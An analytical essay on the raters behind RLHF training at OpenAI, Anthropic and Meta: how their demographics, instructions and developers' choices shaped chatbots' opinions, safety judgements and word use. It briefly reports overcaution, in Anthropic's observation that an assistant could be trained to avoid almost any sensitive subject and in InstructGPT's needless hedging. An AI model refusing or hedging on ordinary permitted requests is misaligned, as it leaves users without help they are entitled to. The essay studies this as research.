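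Participants gave separate verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, and 65% of these were ties, compared with 10% of verdicts on the overall winner. People seem to rarely notice a difference in safety between two models in conversations they start themselves. Raters in the Google experiment saw conversations designed to go wrong, so its results probably exaggerate how often a rater's background would matter in everyday use.

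### Training on one group's ratings

A clear difference between raters may shrink or disappear once a model is trained on their ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this by training separate models on the ratings of different groups. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a shared pool of 1,761 written by a model without safety training.

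Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The differences are smaller than they sound because the percentages come from a type of regression that works with odds. If half of women would give a response at least a certain toxicity rating, about 45% of men probably would. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, with agreement scores on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

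Ali and colleagues then trained chatbots on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. Another AI model scored the results. Chatbots trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than those trained on men's. Chatbots trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and chatbots trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on it than those trained on Black participants'.

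The last two results may seem backwards, since conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the responses. One possible explanation is that raters who give high marks to most responses provide fewer examples of what to avoid.

The effects went in the same direction in all seven base models, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But all seven learned from the same people's ratings, and the results could still be a quirk of the particular men and women in the sample. A comparison with random splits of the raters would have helped test this.

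Technical decisions had effects at least as large as the choice of raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untrained model, while training on the majority rating reduced it by 15.8. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made many such decisions, so a difference between their chatbots could easily have a technical cause.

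### Which choices would have changed

People's backgrounds made the clearest difference when they judged harm, especially in material about race, and when they judged tone or emotional awareness. Background made little difference to whether they preferred a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. There is less evidence about requests to generate text, such as a story, which were the most common kind of prompt in OpenAI's reward-model data (about 46% of its customers' prompts). None of these experiments tested creative writing separately, and it is unclear how far differences in taste in fiction follow the categories in a demographic survey.

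Anthropic's red-team data most resembles the material in the Google experiment, since both consist of attempts to provoke a chatbot. Most of Anthropic's general workers were white, so a more mixed group would probably have made some different choices, particularly about racist content.

Different raters may have changed fewer choices than one would expect from the safety ratings, because Anthropic asked which of two responses was more harmful, not whether each was acceptable. A choice changes only if raters order the two responses differently. If a woman rates two responses 4 and 2 for toxicity and a man rates them 3 and 1, they disagree about both scores but would choose the same response as more harmful.

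Differences in raters' strictness could have affected Meta's safety data more. If two raters both preferred a frank answer to a safe refusal, but only one labelled the frank answer unsafe, Meta would have discarded that rater's choice.

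## Do the trained models resemble their raters?

Outsiders can't retrain InstructGPT with different raters, but they can test the finished models. Some researchers have asked language models opinion-poll questions and looked for the people whose answers are most similar. Others have taken words that chatbots overuse and looked for the English speakers who typically use them. A match with the raters suggests that they influenced the chatbot but doesn't prove it, because other things influence it too.

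### How to poll a language model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by Pew Research Center, on subjects such as guns, privacy and gender. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the researchers could measure how likely each model was to answer A, B, C or D. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100% and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

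For the comparison they used the Wasserstein distance, W, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. For a question with N possible answers,

score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

A perfect match scores 1 and the worst possible match scores 0. The researchers then averaged the scores over all the questions.

Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about crime. In one group, 40% say "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model gives the same answers with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The running totals are 40%, 70% and 90% for the group, and 10%, 30% and 60% for the model. W is the sum of the gaps between them, 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

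A model that always answered "a great deal", the group's most common answer, would also score 0.67. One that chose at random would score 0.83. The measure thus favours models that spread their probability over several answers. This makes sense if a model should reflect the whole range of opinion in a group, but it makes scores for different models hard to compare. OpenAI's ada, which is 500 times smaller than the largest GPT-3 model, scored higher than all the other models for every ideological and income group, probably because its answers were close to random. Comparing how well a single model matches different groups is more informative.

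### OpenAI's models before and after feedback

The table gives some of the scores that Santurkar and colleagues published. The davinci model is the largest version of GPT-3 without any feedback training. OpenAI trained the other three further on human data.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
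| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.698 |
| White | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.762 | 0.698 |
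| Asian | 0.792 | 0.714 | 0.756 | 0.707 |

The base model matched liberals and conservatives equally well, while text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than conservatives by 0.038. It also matched rich and highly educated people better than poor and less educated people, the reverse of the base model. But it matched every group in the table, including liberals, less well than the base model did. This is partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, far higher than liberals did. On religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

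Santurkar and colleagues wrote that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models "line up with" the raters in the InstructGPT survey, whom they described as mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. They added that the survey included almost no one over 65, a group that all nine models matched poorly. In a footnote, they cautioned that they could not claim their method recovers the make-up of the rater pool, because OpenAI had not published the data or the raters behind its commercial models.

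The caution is justified, because only some of the scores fit. The shift toward educated people fits, since 17 of the 19 raters who answered the survey had degrees, but the age scores do not. The base model already matched young adults better than people over 65, by 0.025, and this lead shrank to 0.002 in text-davinci-003. If young raters had pulled the model toward their generation's opinions, the lead should have grown. The lead of Asian over white respondents barely changed, from 0.008 to 0.009. In any case, Pew polled people living in the United States, and Asian Americans are a poor stand-in for raters from the Philippines and Bangladesh. Text-davinci-003 matched agnostics best among religious groups, at 0.716, compared with 0.701 for Catholics and 0.696 for Muslims. Yet nearly half of the raters who gave a nationality came from the Philippines, which is mostly Catholic, or Bangladesh,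 which is mostly Muslim. Individual raters may not have been religious, but these scores don't suggest that the model took its views on religion from them.

The models also differ in more than their raters. According to Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and 002 to imitate answers that people had written, and built 002 on a different base model from davinci. Liberals already had a lead of 0.019 in 002, half of their lead in 003. The lead in 002 could come from the new base model or from the written answers. AI21's feedback-trained model shifted in the same direction, from a conservative lead of 0.014 to a liberal lead of 0.008. Something common to both companies' training may have caused these shifts, though AI21's raters are unknown too.

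### Opinions from seven countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, asked a similar question about countries, and tested one of the models whose raters Meta did not describe. They used 245 poll questions that had been answered by people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They measured how much closer a model's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in each of the other countries, using a different distance measure that ignores the order of the answers.

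| Country compared with the United States | American lead in Llama 2 (base) | American lead in Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The base model was slightly closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, but the chat model was closer to American opinion. The comparison with Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

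Ryan and colleagues found similar trends in three other chatbots, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, whose developers had used GPT-4 instead of people to judge the responses. A model can therefore shift toward American opinion without any American choosing between its responses, so the shift in Llama 2 doesn't show that Meta hired Americans. Human raters may still have influenced the three chatbots indirectly, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback, and some of the chatbots' example answers came from conversations with ChatGPT.

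Ryan and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's preferences carry over to the chatbot trained on it. They gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. The chatbot's ranking was much closer to that of its base model, probably because questions of this kind seldom came up in training. A reward model could therefore learn strong views from raters without passing them on to the chatbot.

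### Which stage of training sets a model's opinions

Ryan and colleagues could not tell which stage of training had changed Llama 2's opinions, because Meta never released the version fine-tuned only on example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to find out. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, trained them first on example answers and then on preferences, and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

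Most of the change came from the example answers. When the smallest Llama model was trained to imitate conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained to imitate a dataset of routine tasks, neutral answers rose by 1 point and supportive answers by 15.

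Bhatia and colleagues concluded that preference training usually changes these values little, but their figures are a bit less clear-cut. With PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Their explanation for the generally smaller effect is still convincing. In the usual preference datasets, the preferred and rejected responses take nearly the same position, so a choice between them carries little information about values. When the researchers built pairs that took opposing positions, preference training did change the models' values, by amounts that depended on the algorithm.

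The same probably applies to InstructGPT, since its raters mostly compared outputs from models that had imitated the same examples. If so, the raters influenced its opinions more by writing answers to about 13,000 prompts than by ranking outputs, though a poll of the finished model can't separate the two effects.

### The "delve" theory

Vocabulary might seem better evidence of raters' influence than opinions, because developers are less likely to give instructions about individual words. In April 2024, the computer scientist and author Paul Graham wrote on X that he had received an email proposal containing "delve", and that the word was a sign of ChatGPT's writing. The Nigerian news site TheCable reported that Nigerians criticized the post. Alex Hern of the Guardian then suggested that raters may have taught ChatGPT to use the word, because AI companies outsource rating work to countries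 such as Nigeria, where "delve" is more common in formal English. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory" on his blog.

ChatGPT did overuse "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 scientific abstracts. "Delves" appeared in them 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 times in abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

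There is much less evidence that Africans rated ChatGPT's answers. Of the 18 InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality, one was Zimbabwean and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. More than half the team gave no nationality, and the survey didn't cover the people who later rated ChatGPT, so it weakens the theory but doesn't refute it. The workers in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* were helping to build a content filter. The article is sometimes taken as support for the theory, but marking a passage as hateful does not teach a chatbot to write "delve" instead of "explore". Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* quotes a rater in Nigeria, which shows that Nigerians do this kind of work but not whether they did it for ChatGPT.

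It is also unclear whether Nigerians use the word unusually often. Juzek and Ward searched collections of English from around the world for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. But most of these collections contain only about a million words, too few to reliably estimate how common a word is if it turns up once or twice per million.

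### Whether raters prefer such words

Even if no dialect favours these words, raters might still prefer text that contains them. In a 2024 study, Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one without. Overall, the participants had no significant preference. When "delve" was in the first sentence, they preferred the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The researchers acknowledged that the test was flawed because they had ChatGPT insert the words, which produced awkward sentences, such as one in which findings "surpass previous knowledge".

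Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried a better design. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before chat training and one from after, continue the same scientific abstracts. The verb "underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the chat model's. They then had the chat model write many versions of 50 abstracts, and picked 30 pairs in which one version contained far more of the words the chat model overused. They left out any version with "delve" or the other 20 words from the earlier study, because those words had become notorious.

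Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and kept 4,039 judgements after removing careless participants. Participants preferred the version with more of the words the chat model overuses 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward called this highly significant, but their main test treats every judgement as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for this, but tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%, which would mean no preference. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, and so a 95% range of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

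Training could turn even this slight preference into a strong one in the chatbot. Under the reward model's loss, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096, between the two versions' scores. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured version by e^(0.096/β). With β = 0.03 (an invented figure), that is e^3.2, or about 25. Real training stops short of the ideal, and a reward model may fail to learn so small a gap.

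The experiment provides little evidence about Africans in particular, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. American raters might have preferred the same versions by the same margin. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters from any country who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, removing the careless participants may have hidden some of the effect. They also point out that raters tend to be young, and that nearly all the overused words were becoming more common before chatbots existed.

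Later training can change a model's vocabulary quickly. Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o mini, a newer OpenAI model, and found that "delves" had fallen from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have intervened, or its raters may have tired of "delve", but a small change in method could also explain some of the difference. The words a chatbot overuses today are therefore poor evidence about the people who rated an earlier version.

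### Llama 2 and Nigerian English

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for a Nigerian influence on overall style. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria in March 2024, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so Chooi reasoned that Nigerians had probably rated outputs for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1. Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred in each model's output and in collections of Nigerian and American writing, and expressed the difference as a distance from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap).

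| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Chat training moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 further from both Nigerian and American English. Chooi concluded that it moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, but Llama 2 only moved less far from the Nigerian texts than from the American ones. The difference was 0.0033, which is tiny compared with the distance of 0.66 between the two collections of human writing. The phrases behind the result included "of the", "it is" and "such as" on the Nigerian side, and "it's a", "i was" and "and then" on the American side. These phrases seem to reflect the difference between formal prose and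 storytelling as much as the difference between the two countries, and Chooi acknowledged that the collections may cover different subjects. The figures could look much the same if Meta wanted a less formal chatbot in 2024 than in 2023.

The link to Nigerian raters is also an inference, since Meta never named its vendors for Llama 2. If Nigerians did rate the model, they don't seem to have passed on their country's opinions. Ryan and colleagues found that chat training moved a smaller version of Llama 2 away from Nigerian opinion and toward American opinion.

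Chooi's counts for "delve" are too small to be useful. The Nigerian collection contained five word pairs with "delve", which could come from as few as three uses. The chat version of Llama 3.1 produced 12 such pairs and the chat version of Llama 2 produced 7, in similar amounts of text. The theory predicts the opposite, but a difference of five could easily be chance.

### A comparison that would isolate the raters

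Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot shows that the later training mattered, but not which part of it, because the example answers, the instructions and the raters are all introduced during that training. Some claims about style are made without even this comparison. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes chatbots' overuse of phrases like "not X but Y" mainly to RLHF, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because its evidence comes only from human writing and finished chatbots, not base models.

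Chooi proposes training identical models on the same example answers, then training each on the judgements of raters from a different English-speaking population. For a clean result, the groups would also have to judge the same responses under the same instructions. The responses would need to differ in the opinions or words under study, since raters can't show a preference for or against "delve" if both answers use it. The researchers should also ask the raters the poll questions and collect samples of their writing. Otherwise they would be comparing the model with the average Nigerian or American rather than with its raters.

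Here too, random splits of the raters would show how much of the difference between models is chance. Suppose a model trained on Nigerians' judgements writes "delve" 30 times per million words, and one trained on Americans' judgements writes it 10 times. If models trained on two random halves of the American group write it 9 and 12 times, the raters' country probably matters. If they write it 5 and 25 times, the difference between countries could easily be chance. The experiment by Ali and colleagues came closest to this design, but it measured neither poll answers nor vocabulary.

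An easier test is possible with existing models. Remotasks shut out Kenyan workers in March 2024, but not Filipino workers. Chooi points out that if raters caused the change between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the change should appear when the models are compared with Kenyan English but not with Philippine English.

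## What commentators concluded

Most commentary on the early rater pools relies on the same few pages of OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers. Critics have concluded that too few people had too much influence, that the raters were unrepresentative, and that the developers' instructions mattered more than the raters did. They have also concluded that developers should document their raters as carefully as pollsters document a sample. The developers had already conceded part of this criticism.

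### A few dozen people

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. They found that most of the projects employed fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model, and called it "striking that so few voices have so much power" over how models behave.

The head count is right for InstructGPT, which had about 40 raters, and for the core of Anthropic's pool. It is probably wrong for Llama 2, which likely had hundreds of raters. Outsiders can't tell whether it is right for ChatGPT, because OpenAI has published much less about the people who rated its later models.

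A head count can also make a pool look broader than it was. Kirk and colleagues noted that five people supplied half of the feedback for WebGPT, OpenAI's earlier web-search project, and that 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's. When some people in a sample count for more than others, survey statisticians calculate an effective number of people:

n_eff = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …)

Here each s is one person's share of the work. If five people each did 10%, their squared shares alone add up to 0.05, so WebGPT's raters were equivalent to at most 20 people sharing the work equally. The same calculation gives at most 31 people for Anthropic.

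Anthropic's figure of 80% for the 20 prolific workers probably describes only the MTurk data at the point when Anthropic drew up its list of select workers. Bai and colleagues also reported that MTurk workers as a whole produced about 80% of the data. All 20 came from MTurk, so if they had made 80% of everything, the other MTurk workers would have made almost nothing. If the 20 kept making the same share of the MTurk data, they made about 64% of the total, and the limit rises from 31 people to 49.

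Having few raters would not have done much damage by itself. Suppose 40% of the public prefers a blunt reply to a gentle one. If a developer drew 40 people at random, a majority of them would prefer the blunt reply only about 7% of the time, or about 13% of the time with 20 people. The larger problem is that nobody drew these raters at random. If OpenAI had hired 4,000 people through the same vendors and screening test, chance would have had less effect, but any leaning the raters shared would have remained.

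Saying that the raters set the chatbots' values also overstates their influence. Few of the prompts called for a value judgement, and the base model and the developers' decisions influenced the answers too.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that OpenAI's sources of feedback have widened since InstructGPT. As of January 2024, ChatGPT users in 193 countries could mark an answer with a thumbs up or down. But they expect these users to be younger and better educated than the public, and those who rate answers may differ from those who don't. It is also unclear how much of this feedback is used in training. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show a screen on which ChatGPT asks the user to choose between two answers, but only presume that OpenAI will use the choice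 to train a reward model.

### Whom the raters should have represented

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that the raters appeared to differ demographically from the general population, which could cause biases that are hard to predict. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already called their raters "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them.

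In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues go further than many of the critics. They describe how the raters shared their influence with the researchers, who wrote the instructions, and with OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. A customer might want something bad for the people using its product, such as a chatbot that keeps them on a website for as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have shown that the technique can align a model with a particular group of people for a particular application, not that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

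This is a good answer to criticism of the research, but it is weaker as a defense of the product because OpenAI's customers were already using these models. The preferences of one small group therefore reached many people who had no say in choosing that group.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked their assistant whether two men should be allowed to marry. It replied that it had no personal opinions, then explained that every US state allows such marriages and that 60% of Americans support them. The researchers thought the focus on the United States might be a problem, and said it probably came from training the model in English with US-based raters. They may be right, but the internet text that the base model learned from also contains a great deal about American law, and they did not test which of the two was responsible.

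Critics have found it hard to say which population a pool of raters should represent. González Barman and colleagues doubt that a panel representing the whole world is feasible. They ask whether a developer should give extra weight to marginalised groups, and whether it should exclude people with sexist views, which would require someone to decide which views are too extreme. Their most practical suggestion is to try pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups and see how much the chatbot changes. Ali and colleagues later did something similar by training separate models on different groups' ratings.

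González Barman and colleagues also argue that individual raters need not be balanced, because a balanced chatbot can emerge from many people who each hold a clear view. The usual reward model makes this harder because it pushes the chatbot toward the majority's preferred reply for every user, including those who want the other one. In the earlier example, 70 raters preferred a secular condolence and 30 a religious one. If the developer added 30 raters who preferred the religious reply, the gap between the two replies' scores would shrink from 0.85 to log(70/60), or 0.15, but training would still push the chatbot toward the secular reply. If the developer then added another 11, training would push it toward the religious reply.

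Casper and colleagues think better methods could solve the problem of choosing raters within RLHF, but they regard using one reward model for a diverse society as a fundamental limitation. They compare it with democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but which people tend to accept more readily than the alternatives. Ouyang and colleagues had likewise written that no system can be aligned with everyone's preferences at once. They suggested training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, so that each group could use the model it endorses. They noted that somebody must still decide which groups get a model, and that one group's model can affect people outside that group.

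Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that even a demographically perfect sample would miss part of what shapes a rater's choice. In their example, a rater who is under acute stress that day asks for advice about stress, gets one reply with practical tips and another with sympathy, and picks the sympathetic one. The reward model has no information about the rater's state, so it learns that sympathy is better than practical advice in general. They propose asking both raters and the chatbot's users about their reasons and circumstances. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), which cites their paper, also takes a participatory approach. Collecting reasons would make each comparison slower and more expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to accept fewer comparisons or fewer raters.

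### Whether the developers mattered more

Some commentators are more concerned with the people who instructed the raters. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) used ideas from psychoanalysis and media theory to study InstructGPT in *Structured Like a Language Model*. They argued that OpenAI's researchers had transferred their own judgements to the model by choosing and instructing the contractors. Casper and colleagues saw a "clear selection effect" in OpenAI's screening test and called the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice".

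In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that there had been no public research on how different instructions would have changed the results. Lodoen and Orchard cite a study by Parmar and colleagues in which annotators picked up biases from the instructions. That finding supports the claim that instructions matter, but the study doesn't compare their influence with that of the annotators' backgrounds, so neither paper shows that the instructions mattered more than the raters.

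InstructGPT's hedging is probably the best example of an instruction to raters affecting a model's behaviour. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to accurately predict the result. Few people of any nationality would prefer that answer unless they had been told to reward uncertainty, as OpenAI had told its raters to do.

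The raters' disagreements suggest a limit to what the instructions achieved. Two of OpenAI's raters chose the same answer about 73% of the time. Suppose they all shared one standard and departed from it only through random slips. If each followed the standard with probability q, then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q = 0.84. Even on this generous assumption, each rater departed from the standard in about one comparison in six. The instructions also can't take credit for all of the other five, since most people would choose a story over a list of writing assignments without being told to.

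The claim about instructions is weaker for Anthropic, which largely let its raters decide what was helpful or harmful. But there is good evidence that Anthropic's other decisions affected the data. In red-team tasks, its raters chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues concluded that this let the assistant learn from the data to avoid harmful requests, but rarely how to deal with them constructively, as a hostage negotiator might. They planned to have raters choose the better response in future. A more diverse group doing the same task would have produced data with the same gap.

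Bai and colleagues also found that they could change the assistant's behaviour by adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in training. At one extreme it avoided almost any sensitive subject, and at the other it almost always engaged. They reported this from experience, without measurements. Still, it suggests that the same raters' choices could have produced very different chatbots, depending on a decision the raters had no part in. The evidence that the developers' overall design mattered a great deal is therefore stronger than the evidence that their written instructions did.

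The developers also chose the goals. Kirk and colleagues argue that words such as "helpful" and "harmless" are widely accepted only because they are abstract, and that people interpret them differently. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that these goals also fail to capture the complexity of human ethics, whether the feedback comes from humans or AI. Replacing raters with an AI model would therefore not solve this problem.

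### Who should decide instead

If developers had this much influence, a better sample of raters would address only part of the criticism. González Barman and colleagues propose that a panel of people with diverse backgrounds should decide the principles behind the instructions and monitor how raters apply them. They cite two examples from OpenAI's instruction sheet, where the company rated a sentence about home-made bombs as highly harmful and a sentence saying that Stalin had good reason to believe his enemies were plotting against him as potentially harmful. The second rating depends much more on a person's view of history. They suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to rule out racist and sexist principles, but acknowledge that people disagree about how to interpret it.

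Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had suggested something similar in 2022, though they called the idea speculative. They wrote that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a high-quality dataset of preferences about how AI should behave. A wider range of people could then take part in decisions that, they said, private companies were making on their own.

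Companies might well use such a dataset. Meta trained its reward models partly on comparisons that Anthropic had released, so developers will use outside preference data when it is free and useful. Legitimacy is the harder problem. Kirk and colleagues consider it dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements that affect a whole society, and would rather stay close to existing law. An expert organisation would be such a group unless the public had some control over its membership. But existing law can't fully solve the problem either, because it rarely settles which of two lawful replies is better.

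### How a survey figure changed

Several commentators misreported OpenAI's published survey. Of the 18 people who gave a nationality, eight (44%) were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The table compares later papers' claims with the survey answers.

| Paper | Claim | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | OpenAI worked with "roughly 50%" Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals | 8 of 18 (44%) |
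| Arzberger and colleagues | They were "50% of all crowdworkers" | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Lodoen and Orchard | They were "50% of all crowd workers" | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| González Barman and colleagues | Almost half of the raters were American and a third Filipino | 3 of 18 (17%) and 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Raters across the field were overwhelmingly US-based, aged 25–34 and had master's degrees | American: 3 of 18; aged 25–34: 9 of 19; master's degree: 7 of 19 |

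The first three claims form a chain. Casper and colleagues rounded 44% up to "roughly 50%" and applied it to the people OpenAI worked with rather than to the survey's respondents. Arzberger and colleagues then dropped "roughly" and added "all". They credited the figure to OpenAI's paper but probably took it from Casper and colleagues, whom they cite just before it. Both papers present the same facts in the same order and then cite the same two studies of bias. Lodoen and Orchard repeated the new version and cited Arzberger and colleagues, although their bibliography also lists OpenAI's paper.

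Rounding the share up to half did little harm, because eight of the 18 people who gave a nationality were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and nine would have been exactly 50%. The phrase "all crowd workers" did more harm, because the other 22 of the team's 40 members gave no nationality. Filipinos and Bangladeshis could have made up half of the team, but only if 12 of those 22 came from the two countries. By 2025, commentators were also using the figure to describe OpenAI's annotators in general, although it came from a single project. None of the people who answered OpenAI's survey for its earlier summarisation project were Bangladeshi.

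That earlier survey may explain why González Barman and colleagues contradicted the InstructGPT table a few paragraphs after reprinting it correctly. Of the 20 people who apparently gave a nationality in 2020, nine (45%) were American and six (30%) were Filipino. These shares fit "almost half" and "a third" much better than the InstructGPT figures do, so González Barman and colleagues probably mixed up the two surveys.

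OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers were among the few with good demographic data, and neither fits Kirk and colleagues' description, though two surveys can't disprove a summary of many projects. Only 12 of Anthropic's 115 general workers had a graduate degree, and only 29 were between 25 and 34. The mention of master's degrees may come from a misreading of Bai and colleagues, who called their MTurk workers "master-qualified", meaning that they had Amazon's "Master" status, not a degree.

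Commentators also misdescribed other Anthropic figures. Casper and colleagues wrote that the company had hired a 68% white group from an initial population that was 82% white. These are the shares for the select and general workers, but about half of the select workers came from Upwork, so Anthropic can't have picked them all from the general MTurk group. Lodoen and Orchard reported 63% agreement among Anthropic's raters, but the figure measures agreement between raters and researchers. They made the same mistake about OpenAI, writing that it had screened for people who agreed with each other, when it had compared candidates with its researchers.

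Casper and colleagues wrote in their overview that the exact cause of the political bias in OpenAI's models was unclear. González Barman and colleagues drew on that overview but weakened the caveat, writing that such bias seems to be associated with the make-up of the rater pool. As the poll comparisons show, the pool is only one of several possible causes.

These versions and the correct one all support the general conclusion that the pool was unrepresentative, but they suggest different biases. Readers of Lodoen and Orchard might worry that ChatGPT reflects the values of two Asian countries, and readers of Kirk and colleagues that it reflects those of American graduates. The InstructGPT survey is too small to establish either bias.

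### The workers in Kenya

Another common mistake is to treat the Kenyan workers in TIME's 2023 investigation as InstructGPT's raters. In a paper about RLHF, Casper and colleagues mention these workers, whom OpenAI paid less than $2 an hour through a contractor. Their next sentence is about how to select people for RLHF research, so a reader could easily conclude that the Kenyans had ranked chatbot responses, although Casper and colleagues did not write that.

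The Kenyan workers labelled text for a filter, a separate model that estimates whether a passage belongs to a forbidden category. Magee and colleagues describe a filter OpenAI offered to programmers that scored text for sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment. Such a filter can block a chatbot's reply, but unlike a reward model, it doesn't teach the chatbot to prefer one harmless reply to another.

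The Kenyan workers on the filter project earned less than $2 an hour, but that isn't evidence of what OpenAI paid the InstructGPT raters. The investigation also doesn't show that Kenyan preferences shaped InstructGPT's style or opinions. The workers' values may still have affected what users see, because deciding whether a passage is hateful can require a value judgement, and the filter was trained on those decisions. The criticism of their pay and of the distressing material they had to read applies whether or not they also took part in RLHF.

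### Documenting raters like survey respondents

Kirk and colleagues found solid documentation of the raters, such as a demographic breakdown, in only nine of the 50 papers they reviewed. The nine include OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT and Anthropic's papers on its assistant and on red-teaming. So OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted detailed criticism partly because they disclosed more than most, while Meta published no demographic figures for critics to examine.

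Casper and colleagues published a list of details that developers should disclose to the public or auditors. It includes how they selected and trained their raters, how they chose the examples to rate, what kind of feedback they collected, how they checked its consistency, and how the reward model handled disagreement. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published the same month, covers much of this. It describes four selection tests, the rating scale and the loss function, but readers can't tell what country any rater lived in. A company could therefore meet much of this standard while revealing almost nothing about who its raters were.

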